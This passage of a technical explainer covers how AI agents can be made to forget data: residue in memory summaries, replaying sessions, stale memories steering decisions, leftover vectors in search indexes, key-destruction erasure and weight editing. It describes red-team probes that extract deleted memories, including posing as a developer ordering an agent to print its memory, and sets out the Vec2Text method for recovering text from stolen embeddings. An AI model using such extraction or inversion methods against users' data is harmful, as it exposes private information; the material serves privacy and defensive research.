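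After each deletion they questioned the agent in three ways. They asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as a developer ordering it to print its memory. The Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that the agent still repeats exactly, calculated separately for each tier, meaning the original messages or the summaries:

residue(tier) = codes recovered from that tier after deletion / codes planted

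overall residue = the larger of the two

The overall residue is the larger of the figures for the messages and the summaries, so a low figure for one does not offset a high figure for the other. If an agent repeats none of 150 codes from the messages and 30 of 150 from the summaries, the overall residue is 0.20. Averaging the two figures would give 0.10.

Raw-only deletion worked when the store held only original messages. With key-fact summaries, it left a residue of 0.21 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With one-sentence summaries, Gemma's residue was 0.19. All three deletion modes that also acted on the summaries reduced the residue to zero.

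A residue of about 20% does not mean that raw-only deletion removed the other 80%. With key-fact summaries, Gemma's residue was also 0.21 when nobody deleted anything. Most of the codes had already disappeared when the model wrote the summaries, and deleting the originals had no measurable effect on the rest. In a larger run with 500 histories, key-fact summaries reduced the share of codes that questioning could extract from 73% to 29% for Gemma and from 70% to 28% for GPT-4o-mini, a cut of about 60%. (An earlier abstract by Chen and colleagues gives cuts of 76% and 64%, and credits only full purge and tombstone with reaching zero.)

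The deletion test covered only 50 histories, and its 95% interval for Gemma with key-fact summaries runs from 0.15 to 0.26. A bigger problem for the payments team is that full purge and tombstone require knowing the exact string to remove. Only re-summarising can be applied to a belief that has no fixed wording. The team would correct the notes, giving the outage as the explanation, and have the agent write the weekly summary again.

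### Replaying a run without one input

Rebuilding summaries repairs a store, but when an agent is in the middle of a job, the fact is also in its conversation, its plans and the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, judge such an agent against an otherwise identical one that never saw the fact.

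Suppose a session has T steps and the unwanted input arrives at step τ. Up to step τ − 1 the agent and its twin are identical, so the system can go back to that point and reuse everything before it. Any later step may depend on the input. The system therefore removes the input and runs the rest again:

steps to repeat = T − τ + 1

If the input arrived at step 31 of 40, the system repeats ten steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method limited to reading saved data and running the agent forward can do better in the worst case. During the replay, read-only tools run again from a snapshot or return their recorded results. The system simulates actions with outside effects so the agent does not, for example, send the same e-mail twice.

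They tested this in 280 sessions with Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. When only the memory record was deleted, the agent leaked the information in 86% to 100% of sessions, the same as without any deletion. Telling the agent to forget stopped all leaks in response to an ordinary task in one of the three sets of sessions, but in each set, at least one of six follow-up questions always brought the information out. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was often enough.

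Cutting only the passage itself out of the cache also failed, with leaks in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had already used it to compute the cached results for later text. Removing everything derived from the passage stopped the leaks but left the agent without summaries and plans it would have had if it had never seen the passage, which changed its actions. Replay stopped the leaks, and the agent then acted the same way as one restarted from scratch.

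Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Ordinary caching can achieve most of that reduction, since a restart that used it recomputed only 202. Replay reduced the number further by skipping later steps that did not depend on the forgotten input. Half of the later steps in these sessions were independent in this way, and the researchers told the system which ones they were. When every later step depends on the input, replay recomputes as many tokens as the cached restart.

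The guarantee holds only if all later inputs would have been the same. This condition fails when a person has reacted to what the agent said, as an engineer might after reading that payments failures were noise. Replay also cannot undo a release that has already gone out.

Replay is practical when someone notices a mistake the same afternoon. But the payments belief is a month old, so the team would have to repeat nearly everything since that Monday.

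### From random codes to conclusions

Random codes are useful in experiments because nobody can guess one, so an agent that repeats a code must have had it in memory. But they probably understate how much of the payments belief would survive in a summary, because summaries are meant to keep conclusions, such as "payments failures are noise", and drop details. Chen and colleagues checked which facts remained usable as summaries became shorter. For Gemma, recall of facts that depend on an exact string fell from 40% to 32%, while recall of facts that can be paraphrased fell only from 44% to 43%.

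Exact matching also misses a belief that is restated in other words. Language models can judge the replies instead. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) used a panel of three models and counted a leak when at least two reported one. In systems that actually deleted entries, direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of the deleted facts, but 18.3% could be recovered from related text that the user had not deleted. The panel's verdicts matched those of human annotators about 92% of the time on a sample of 100. When only one of the three judges reported a leak, the annotators agreed with the panel just 37.5% of the time.

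Judges also need testing on controls, where the agent never received the information. Yao and colleagues dropped their judge after it reported leaks in 34% of such cases. MemCut, by Zhang and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions instead of a judge. The wrong options differ from the right one in a single detail. The model may decline to answer, and it must choose correctly with the options in both orders. Models without access to memory recovered nothing on this test.

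The payments belief does its damage when the agent acts on it, even if the agent never states it. Yao and colleagues tested for this by having an agent choose between two nearly equivalent providers, one of which was ruled out by a preference the user had since withdrawn. An agent restarted without the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time because of its own leanings. The same agent avoided it every time after the researchers deleted the memory record, told it to forget, or removed the exact words from the whole transcript. When they removed the original message but kept the agent's own notes, it avoided the provider 80% of the time. The agent never mentioned the reason in any of these cases, so searching its replies would not have revealed the problem. After replay, the figure was 32% again.

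*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the payments case. An agent running a business inherits six one-line memories. One is that a targeted discount drove customers away and must not be used again. A newer record withdraws that finding, but nobody has updated the memory. Before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut, the agent may look up the source records of two memories, and a lookup shows any newer record that replaces the old one.

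Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the discount's record in only about one episode in five. Their decisions followed the outdated memory in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in a repeat. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups to supply the right record, 145 of 150 decisions followed the newer finding. In a related test, the share of correct decisions rose by 89 percentage points when one added sentence told the models to prefer checking memories that limit an option they were considering. The payments team therefore has reason not to rely on filing a record of the outage beside Monday's logs, because the agent may never open the logs if the summary still lists payments under known noise.

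Decisions are harder to interpret than codes, because a decision can still be right for another reason. The checklist's exception, for example, is still valid on 4 December because the bank is closed. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests such cases. In its simplest task, a candidate is chosen because of a priority rule, and the priority is then withdrawn. Sometimes the same candidate also has the highest score and should still be chosen. Ten open models answered correctly 93.1% of the time when the choice should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Brief reasoning before the answer raised the second figure to 74.5%.

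The payments team therefore needs a second release test, in addition to the one with a planted fault. In the second test, set on 4 December, the bank's closed server causes the failures, so the agent should let the release through. An agent that stops both releases may no longer hold the false belief, but it has also lost a valid exception.

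## Deleted vectors left in index files, and erasure by destroying keys

Suppose the team deletes a vector entry that names the firm the shop plans to buy. Searches stop returning the entry, and the agent no longer gives the name, however it is questioned. But the name may still be in the database's files, where someone who copies the disk or finds an old backup can look for it. This can defeat the purpose of deleting a secret, but it hardly matters for the payments belief, because the agent reaches its vector memory only through searches.

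### How an index marks a vector as deleted

A small store can compare a query with every embedding it holds, but the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of entries. Many larger stores use HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), an index that Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (2016). It arranges the vectors as a layered graph, in which each node is a vector linked to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every node, and each higher layer contains a random selection of the nodes in the layer below, with longer links.

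A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current node, it drops down a layer and continues from there. In the bottom layer it collects the closest vectors it finds and returns the top few. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

The links make deletion awkward, because an unwanted node may be a stepping stone to others. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, distinguish three methods:

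- Logical deletion, also called soft deletion, puts a flag on the node. Searches still pass through it but leave it out of their results.
- Physical deletion removes the node, its vector and all links to it.
- Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the remaining vectors.

In tests by Yamashita and colleagues, flagging was the fastest way to delete vectors, and rebuilding the index gave the best searches afterwards. Flagging made searches less accurate with each round of updates, whereas with physical deletion accuracy fell somewhat and then levelled off. For applications that need high accuracy, they recommend flagging until accuracy nears the required minimum and then rebuilding. This schedule is sensible for search quality, but a deleted vector may stay in memory and on disk until the next rebuild.

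A vector flagged as deleted is suppressed but stays in the index until something removes or overwrites it, and how long that takes depends on the software. According to *Curator* (2024), a paper on vector indexes, an HNSW index may overwrite a deleted vector by reusing its slot when a new vector arrives. This could take a long time in a store that receives few new entries. The database Weaviate also cleans up deletion marks every 300 seconds by default, though cleanup can take longer in large indexes, according to its *Vector index* page.

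### Recovering text from a vector

A leftover vector would be harmless if nobody could read it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that short texts are often recoverable. Their method, Vec2Text, looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen vector e:

recovered text = the x that maximises cos(embed(x), e)

Nobody could try every possible text, so the method improves a guess step by step:

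1. A trained language model turns the stolen vector into a first guess.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that the store used.
3. A second trained model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the similarity stops rising.

At its strongest setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Longer passages are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the method recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but 8% of those of about 81 tokens. Sensitive details can leak even when few passages are recovered exactly. In a test on short excerpts from clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered 26% of the excerpts exactly but 89% of the patients' full names.

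Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same attack on newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. For Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. Code snippets were harder to recover from both models. The tests allowed only five corrections and followed one guess at a time, so a more thorough attack might recover more. Entries in an agent's memory are often about this short, such as "Payment test suite is flaky, safe to skip", which has 41 characters.

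### What Ghost Vectors found in three databases

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems together in *Ghost Vectors*. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into each of three systems, deleted a tenth of the extracts and then examined the files directly.

In ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, the normal interface returned nothing for the deleted records, but the directory stayed the same size. The underlying index library still returned all 500 deleted vectors, virtually identical to the originals. FAISS, a search library, has no way to delete from the type of HNSW index tested, so its vectors remained in the index.

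The evidence for Weaviate is much weaker. The researchers could not extract its vectors, so they relied on the size of its files, which grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. The files would also grow if Weaviate had just written deletion marks and not yet run its cleanup, so the growth does not show that it keeps deleted vectors indefinitely.

They then applied Vec2Text to the recovered vectors and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The deleted Wikipedia extracts scored 0.207. A score of about 0.073 is a fairer baseline than the paper's 0.000 for encrypted vectors. Vec2Text got that score after the researchers had added enough random noise to destroy the vectors, because it still wrote fluent generic text that shared some words with the original by chance.

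The method recovered only fragments of the texts, but some were sensitive. From 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places. From 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. It produced no correct surnames from 200 vectors of pure noise, so guessing does not explain the names it recovered.

On real clinical notes, the attack almost completely failed, scoring near 0.005. Extra training on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a more thorough search raised it to 0.232 on the records the researchers retained. The attacker also needs a version of Vec2Text trained for the right embedding model. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that the attack works across models, but their test only checked that the recovered texts and the originals had similar embeddings in other models. Their attack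 scored 0.020 on OpenAI embeddings, which it had not been trained on. Training a version for another model takes effort but no secret information. Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs for text-embedding-3-small in about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

### True deletion and keys per epoch

Flagged vectors may also affect which other vectors a search finds, even though no search can return them. In an index of 1,000 vectors, the researchers compared flagging 50 vectors with removing them. Queries took 34.8 microseconds with the vectors flagged, the same as before the deletion, and 33.3 microseconds after removal. Between the two methods, 95% of neighbour sets differed. All the queries lay very close to deleted vectors, so ordinary searches would probably change less.

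As a remedy, the paper proposes a separate key for each epoch, the period between one of a user's deletion requests and the next. When a request arrives, the system encrypts the vectors with the current epoch's key, destroys the key and starts a new epoch. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and Vec2Text recovered nothing from the encrypted vectors. The encrypted nodes remain in the graph and reduce search accuracy somewhat until a cleanup removes them.

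This is a form of cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data instead of the data. It is useful when nobody can overwrite every copy. If a store encrypts each record on arrival, its backups contain only encrypted text, and destroying a record's key makes that record unreadable in all of them.

The paper's epoch keys do not give this benefit, because the system encrypts vectors only when the deletion request arrives. Vectors extracted earlier remain readable, as the paper acknowledges. Its comparison with rebuilding is therefore uneven. It gives rebuilding the same score as flagging, 0.207, because an attacker may have copied the index beforehand, but epoch keys would not stop that attacker either.

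The system issues a signed receipt for each deletion. It computes a hash of the user's identifier, the old and new epoch numbers and the time, and the operator signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it, but the signature doesn't show that the operator destroyed the encryption key. The researchers point out that even an honest operator could fail to destroy it if it was stored in SQLite, a widely used database that does not overwrite deleted rows immediately. They recommend keeping keys in separate secure hardware.

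Properly destroying an epoch key makes only the vectors encrypted with it unreadable. If the agent has copied the firm's name into a summary encrypted with a different key, the summary stays readable.

### A key that can lose one branch

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses this with Linera, a memory store in which the key to a summary depends on the keys to everything the agent wrote it from. Linera starts with a puncturable key, a master key that the owner can change so that it can no longer compute one particular record's key but can still compute all the others.

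The master key begins as one secret random number, the root. Hashing the root with a 0 in front gives one new number, and hashing it with a 1 in front gives another. Repeating this on each new number builds a tree, with four numbers at the next level, then eight, and so on. Each record has a tag made of 0s and 1s that describes a path down the tree, and the number at the end of the path is the record's secret. Anyone who holds a number can compute the numbers below it but not those above it, because a hash cannot be run backwards.

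With tags of three digits there are eight records. To puncture record 010, the owner erases every number on the path to it and keeps the neighbour of each:

```
erase:  root, 0, 01, 010
keep:   1     leads to 100, 101, 110 and 111
        00    leads to 000 and 001
        011   is itself a record's secret
```

The three remaining numbers are enough to compute the other seven secrets, but not the secret for 010. Linera uses tags of 32 digits, so each puncture adds at most 32 numbers to the master key. After 100 deletions the key took up about 95 kilobytes, and the owner can shrink it by encrypting the surviving records under a new root.

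### From parents' keys to the whole closure

Write F(tag) for the secret at the end of a record's path, and H for a standard function that mixes several secrets into a new key. Linera computes keys as follows:

key(source record) = F(its tag)

key(derived record) = H(key of parent 1, ..., key of parent m, F(its tag))

The parents of a derived record are all the records that were in the model's context when it wrote that record. Ohrimenko used this rule to define tainted messages. Ameur and colleagues call it the sound rule because it captures every influence that came through the context.

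Suppose message s names the firm, the agent writes the weekly summary r from s and other messages, and later writes the release checklist w from r. Then

key(r) = H(key(s), keys of the other messages, F(tag of r))

key(w) = H(key(r), F(tag of w))

When the team punctures s, nobody can compute key(s). Computing key(r) requires key(s), computing key(w) requires key(r), and so on along the chain, so one puncture makes the whole closure unreadable. The team doesn't have to find or even remember the summary or the checklist, and copies of them in old backups become unreadable too.

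Linera does look up the closure, because it must drop any keys cached in working memory and repair the search index. It stores embeddings in encrypted groups, and the key to each group depends on the keys of all the records in it. Before puncturing a record, Linera decrypts the affected groups, and afterwards it rewrites them without the closure. Old copies of a group become unreadable, so deleted vectors can't be recovered from them as they were in *Ghost Vectors*.

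Each derived record's key includes F(its tag), so the owner can also puncture a derived record alone. This makes the record and its descendants unreadable but leaves its sources intact.

### What the security theorem covers

The theorem covers an attacker who sees every encrypted file the system has ever written, including overwritten versions and backups, and who obtains the current master key after the deletion. For each record in the closure, the attacker may also propose two texts of equal length, one of which the system stores. Under the theorem, the attacker cannot tell which one the system stored, except with negligible probability.

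The proof assumes that the encryption is secure and that the hash functions behave like random functions. A second proof replaces the assumption about hashing with weaker ones. Ameur and colleagues calculate that an attacker's gain from guessing keys is below 2^−155, even with 2^64 attempts at each hash function, a billion deletions and a billion keys.

The attacker must not have had the master key before the deletion. If a nightly backup includes the master key as it was on Sunday, puncturing a record on Monday does not protect that record from anyone who holds Sunday's copy. The encrypted records can go into ordinary backups, but the key has to be kept somewhere its old versions can be erased.

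A separate result concerns what the surviving records can reveal. If Linera has recorded every parent, and the sources are statistically independent of one another, then nothing outside the closure depends on the forgotten source. This leaves three gaps that no method of storage can close:

- **Weights.** If someone has trained the model on the message, the model may retain the firm's name whatever happens to the store.
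- **Repeated statements.** If a colleague mentioned the firm in a second message, that message keeps its own key. Messages that only imply the name remain too, because real messages are rarely independent.
- **Earlier copies.** If someone pasted the summary into an e-mail before the deletion, the e-mail is still readable.

The theorem also does not cover data in the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion. The list of parents is not encrypted, so an attacker can learn that a deleted record existed, when the agent stored it, roughly how long it was and how many records derived from it.

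### Seventy-one planted secrets

For their main test, Ameur and colleagues used LoCoMo, a set of ten very long conversations between two people. They added 71 messages with invented secrets, such as a new door code and the name of a building's manager. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then wrote a summary and a list of facts for each session, with three earlier memories in its context. After the user asked the system to forget all 71 messages, the attacker received every file and the current keys.

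The attacker recovered something about 70 of the 71 secrets with logical deletion, 67 with either a separate key for each record or epoch keys, and none with Linera.

A secret counts as recovered even if only its topic was found, such as the fact that there was a door code. In 60 of the 67 cases, though, the exact secret was readable in something the model had written. An earlier run with a smaller model and 35 secrets shows where the leaks came from. The table counts secrets, except in the last column.

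| Method | Exact secret in a readable record | Exact secret in raw files | Identified from a vector | Topic in a derived record | Any of these | Records erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 14 | 35 | 26 | 22 | 35 | 35 |
| One key per record, or epoch keys | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Linera, three likeliest parents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 56 |
| Linera, all parents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 526 |

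After logical deletion, the text was easier to recover than the vectors. All 35 deleted messages remained as readable text in unused parts of the database file. To identify a secret from its vector, the attacker had to pick the true sentence from 100 that differed only in the number and name, and succeeded for 26 secrets. A team worried about leftover vectors should first check whether the deleted text is still in the file.

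Encrypting each record separately removed the leftovers in the files but none of the copies that the model had made. To remove those copies, the deletion must also cover the derived records. In the third row, Linera treats the three records in the context that are most similar to the new one as its likely parents, instead of recording every parent. This erased far fewer records but missed three secrets that the model had included in summaries.

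The theorem predicts the zeros in the last row, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The comparison doesn't include a system that, like MemoRepair, deletes the whole closure from unencrypted files. The raw-files column suggests what such a system could leave behind.

### The old text in Mem0's history table

Ameur and colleagues also examined Mem0 version 2.2.1. When a developer deletes a memory, Mem0 writes the old text to a history table in a separate database. This helps someone who wants to find out what changed, but it also means that a deleted secret is still stored.

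They gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote eleven memories from them. They then searched for each secret's topic and deleted the three memories that matched. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. In a run with 60 messages, Mem0 deleted 20 memories, and six secrets remained in the history table.

When Mem0 used Linera as its store, the attacker found none of the secrets in either run, but only one of the eleven memories survived the short run and three of 130 survived the long one. Mem0 includes the last ten messages in the context whenever it extracts new facts, so a forgotten message becomes a parent of everything the model writes soon afterwards.

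### How much goes with each deletion

The loss follows a simple rule. Suppose the agent wrote a derived record from f source messages, counting those that reached it through earlier summaries. If the user forgets each message with probability p, each message survives with probability 1 − p. The record stays readable only if all f of them survive:

probability of survival = (1 − p)^f

When users forget 1% of messages, about 3.9% of records with four sources are lost (1 − 0.99^4), as are 71.8% of records with 126 sources (1 − 0.99^126).

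Ameur and colleagues tested this on two of the conversations by varying how much context the model had. In the first four set-ups, it extracted facts from a few consecutive messages at a time, with no earlier memories. In the last set-up, it worked from a whole session plus earlier memories.

| Context | Average f | Predicted loss from the average f | Predicted loss from each record's own f | Measured loss |
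|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 2.0 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 messages | 7.0 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 11.1% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Whole session and earlier memories | 126.2 | 71.9% | 67.3% | 64.4% |

In the last row, using the average f overstates the loss because f varies widely between records. For example, if one record has 2 sources and another has 250, the average is 126, which gives a 71.8% chance of loss. The two records actually survive with probabilities of 98.0% and 8.1%, so their average chance of loss is 46.9%. The figures differ because a record with 250 sources is already almost certain to be lost, so adding more sources hardly raises its risk. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each record and then take the average. For short contexts, f varies too little for this to matter.

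The remaining gap, between 67.3% and 64.4%, may be chance, because the researchers averaged only three random selections of messages, and records with the same sources survive or disappear together. In the larger run on all ten conversations, the prediction was 77.2% and the measured loss was 73.0%.

The formula also assumes that users choose what to forget at random. Real requests are more likely to concern one topic or one week. Messages from the same session share many of their descendants, so deleting ten of them would usually remove less than deleting ten spread over a year. By contrast, deleting a record that the agent loads in every session, like the payments line, also removes everything the agent wrote afterwards.

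### What rewriting brings back

Much of the loss is temporary, because the agent can write new summaries from the messages that survive. The next table gives scores for the larger run, in which the model answered questions from its derived records alone. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct one. They cover only questions answerable from the surviving messages.

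| Context | Nothing forgotten | 1% forgotten | 1%, after rewriting | 10% forgotten | 10%, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session and earlier memories | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| 4 messages | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Rewriting restored essentially all of the lost accuracy. When the model processed whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages meant rewriting the memory of 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics card. When it processed four messages at a time, it had to redo only 57 short passages.

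Rewriting summaries works only if the store still has the original messages, so a system that discards conversations after summarizing them can't use this method.

Short contexts gave better answers even before any deletion, at least with these small models, so they look like the better choice for an agent that must honour requests to forget. But with short contexts the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word into derived records, compared with 60 with whole sessions. Shortening the context without also deleting derived records could therefore make a leak worse. A coding agent also can't always use short contexts, since it may need a month of notes to understand one failing test.

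Encryption takes little time. In a store of a million records, writing one took 0.28 milliseconds and a typical deletion took 9 milliseconds. When the agent had written summaries from earlier summaries, a deletion in a store of 100,000 records typically affected 13,023 records and took 60 milliseconds. Search is slower, at about a third of a second for a million records, because Linera compares the query with every vector instead of using an HNSW graph.

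### Why secrecy does not correct a false belief

If the payments team keeps all its text and vector records in Linera and punctures the line in the notes, every record the agent wrote with that line in context becomes unreadable. Monday's three test logs stay readable because they are the line's sources, not its descendants.

When the agent rewrites what it has lost, it can therefore draw the same mistaken conclusion from the logs again. This would not violate the guarantee, which is only that the new records do not depend on the deleted line.

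Puncturing the logs as well would prevent that inference, but the agent would be no better prepared for the next outage. Correcting the belief requires information that the store never contained, and destroying keys cannot supply it.

Ameur and colleagues treat repairing wrong memories as a problem of integrity, separate from confidentiality, although both kinds of repair can use the same record of what each memory was derived from.

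Ordinary withdrawal and rewriting are therefore enough for the payments belief, once the team has stored an account of the outage. If the tests turn out to be unreliable after all, the team can undo a withdrawal but not a puncture. The team trained the adapter on the agent's logs before any of these changes, and neither correcting a record nor destroying a key alters its weights.

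## Editing or unlearning one fact in a model's shared weights

Suppose the payments team had trained the model's own weights on the agent's logs. The team could detach an adapter, but it can't detach these weights, because they also hold everything else the model can do, for every project that uses it. There are two ways to remove the belief without redoing the training. Model editing changes weights so that the model gives a new answer instead of the old one. Unlearning tries to leave the model as if it had never learned the old answer.

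### Why a fact has no address

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's hidden state, a list of numbers, in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms each token's hidden state separately. Both steps multiply the numbers by large matrices of weights. In the simplest design, every token passes through the same matrices, so the weights that help complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" are also used to answer questions about payments. Training adjusted these weights slightly for every example and did not reserve any of them for this fact.

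Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of this computation that matter most to a fact. They gave each prompt to the model in three ways:

1. They ran it normally and saved every hidden state.
2. They ran it with random noise on the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually spoiled the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run, restored one saved state at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered.

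The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Restoring a feed-forward output at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output there raised it by only 1.6.

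This shows where the model computes the answer, which is not quite the same as where it stores the fact. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rank-one editing

Newer methods have overtaken ROME (rank-one model editing), which comes from the same paper, but it shows clearly what editing a fact involves. It treats one matrix W in a feed-forward step as a store of keys and values. A key k is a list of numbers that represents a subject. Multiplying it by W gives a value v, which carries what the model recalls about that subject:

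W k ≈ v

All the pairs share one matrix, so nobody can lift out a single pair. ROME overwrites one instead:

1. Choose a middle layer. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over best to rephrased questions at layer 18.
2. Compute the key k\*. The researchers put 50 short random openings in front of the subject and averaged the numbers that reached W at the subject's last token.
3. Compute the new value v\*. An optimiser searches for the output that makes the model give the new answer, while a penalty keeps its continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was. The weights stay fixed during this search.
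4. Replace W with a matrix that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the team wants and the value W gives now. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are a sample of the model's keys, so it measures which directions are most common among those keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a rank-one matrix, hence the name.

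This example shows the calculation in two dimensions, with invented numbers. W starts as the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The sample has two keys, (2, 0) for the login tests and (0, 1) for the shipping labels, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key for the payments tests is (1, 1). Its current value is also (1, 1), and the edit should change it to (3, 1).

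```
v* − W k*       = (2, 0)
C⁻¹k*           = (0.25, 1)
(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*     = 1.25
Λ               = (1.6, 0)

new W = [1  0]  +  [0.4  1.6]  =  [1.4  1.6]
        [0  1]     [0    0  ]     [0    1  ]
```

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as intended. It also changes the value for the login tests from (2, 0) to (2.8, 0) and the value for the shipping labels from (0, 1) to (1.6, 1). The squared changes add up to 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2. Without C in the formula, they would have added up to 5. ROME keeps these side effects as small as possible, but it can't avoid them here because the payments key is a mixture of the other two. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which lets keys overlap less, but they also store many more facts.

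Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in all but a handful of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the question. For questions about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. The test is lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, so the model might still write something else.

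ROME also has limits that matter for the payments belief. It has to write a new answer in place of the old one, so it can correct a belief but not delete it. It edits a fact in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" require two edits. It is also designed for facts with a subject, a relation and an object. "Ignore payments failures" is closer to a habit, and the researchers did not test such beliefs.

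### What else should change

When one fact changes, others should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for this called RippleEdits. In its running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The last column applies the same six tests to an edit stating that a failed payments test now means a real fault.

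| Test | After Prince gains a sibling | After the payments edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The sibling also has Prince as a sibling | Payments is no longer a noisy test suite |
| Combination with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new one's | A real fault stops a release, so a failed payments test does too |
| Combination with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records change | Failures in "the suite that uses the bank's server" are real |
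| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | The same holds for "the checkout tests" |
| Other answers to the same question | His sister Tyka Nelson is still his sister | Failures in other suites still count |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | His mother stays the same | The tests still take nine minutes |

The benchmark covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. They scored at least 86.8% on questions that used another name for the subject, but much lower on most other types of question. On logical consequences, ROME scored 53.8% with GPT-J for random facts and 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more related facts to update. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries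 to extend edits to related facts using logical rules, still calls logical consequences the hardest category.

Of 200 wrong answers LLaMA gave after ROME edited its weights, only 20.5% contained the old answer, 45% were refusals, and the rest were other wrong or irrelevant answers. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on the larger GPT-NeoX.

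### No agreed standard for a rational edit

RippleEdits relies on knowing what should follow from an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that in general nobody knows this, because editing is a form of belief revision and inherits problems that philosophers have not solved. They list twelve of these problems.

Several problems concern what the edit means. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, whether it should treat both as American, both as Canadian or something else depends on its other beliefs, which nobody who runs an edit checks. An edit also doesn't include a source or context. For example, "The payments tests are reliable" doesn't explain whether November's failures came from an outage, a real fault or a mistake in the logs.

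Edits are also hard to evaluate. People who label test data can't say how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous, so they can't say how much an edit should change the model's estimate. Most benchmarks also test edits that replace true answers with false ones. Earlier work found this easier than correcting a mistake, which is what the payments team needs to do.

The most basic objection is that a model may have no single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors and may express different authors' views in different contexts. Training for truthful answers pushes it towards one consistent view, but Hase and colleagues think it is unclear how far. A few steps of training on one sentence also look much more like text prediction than weighing evidence.

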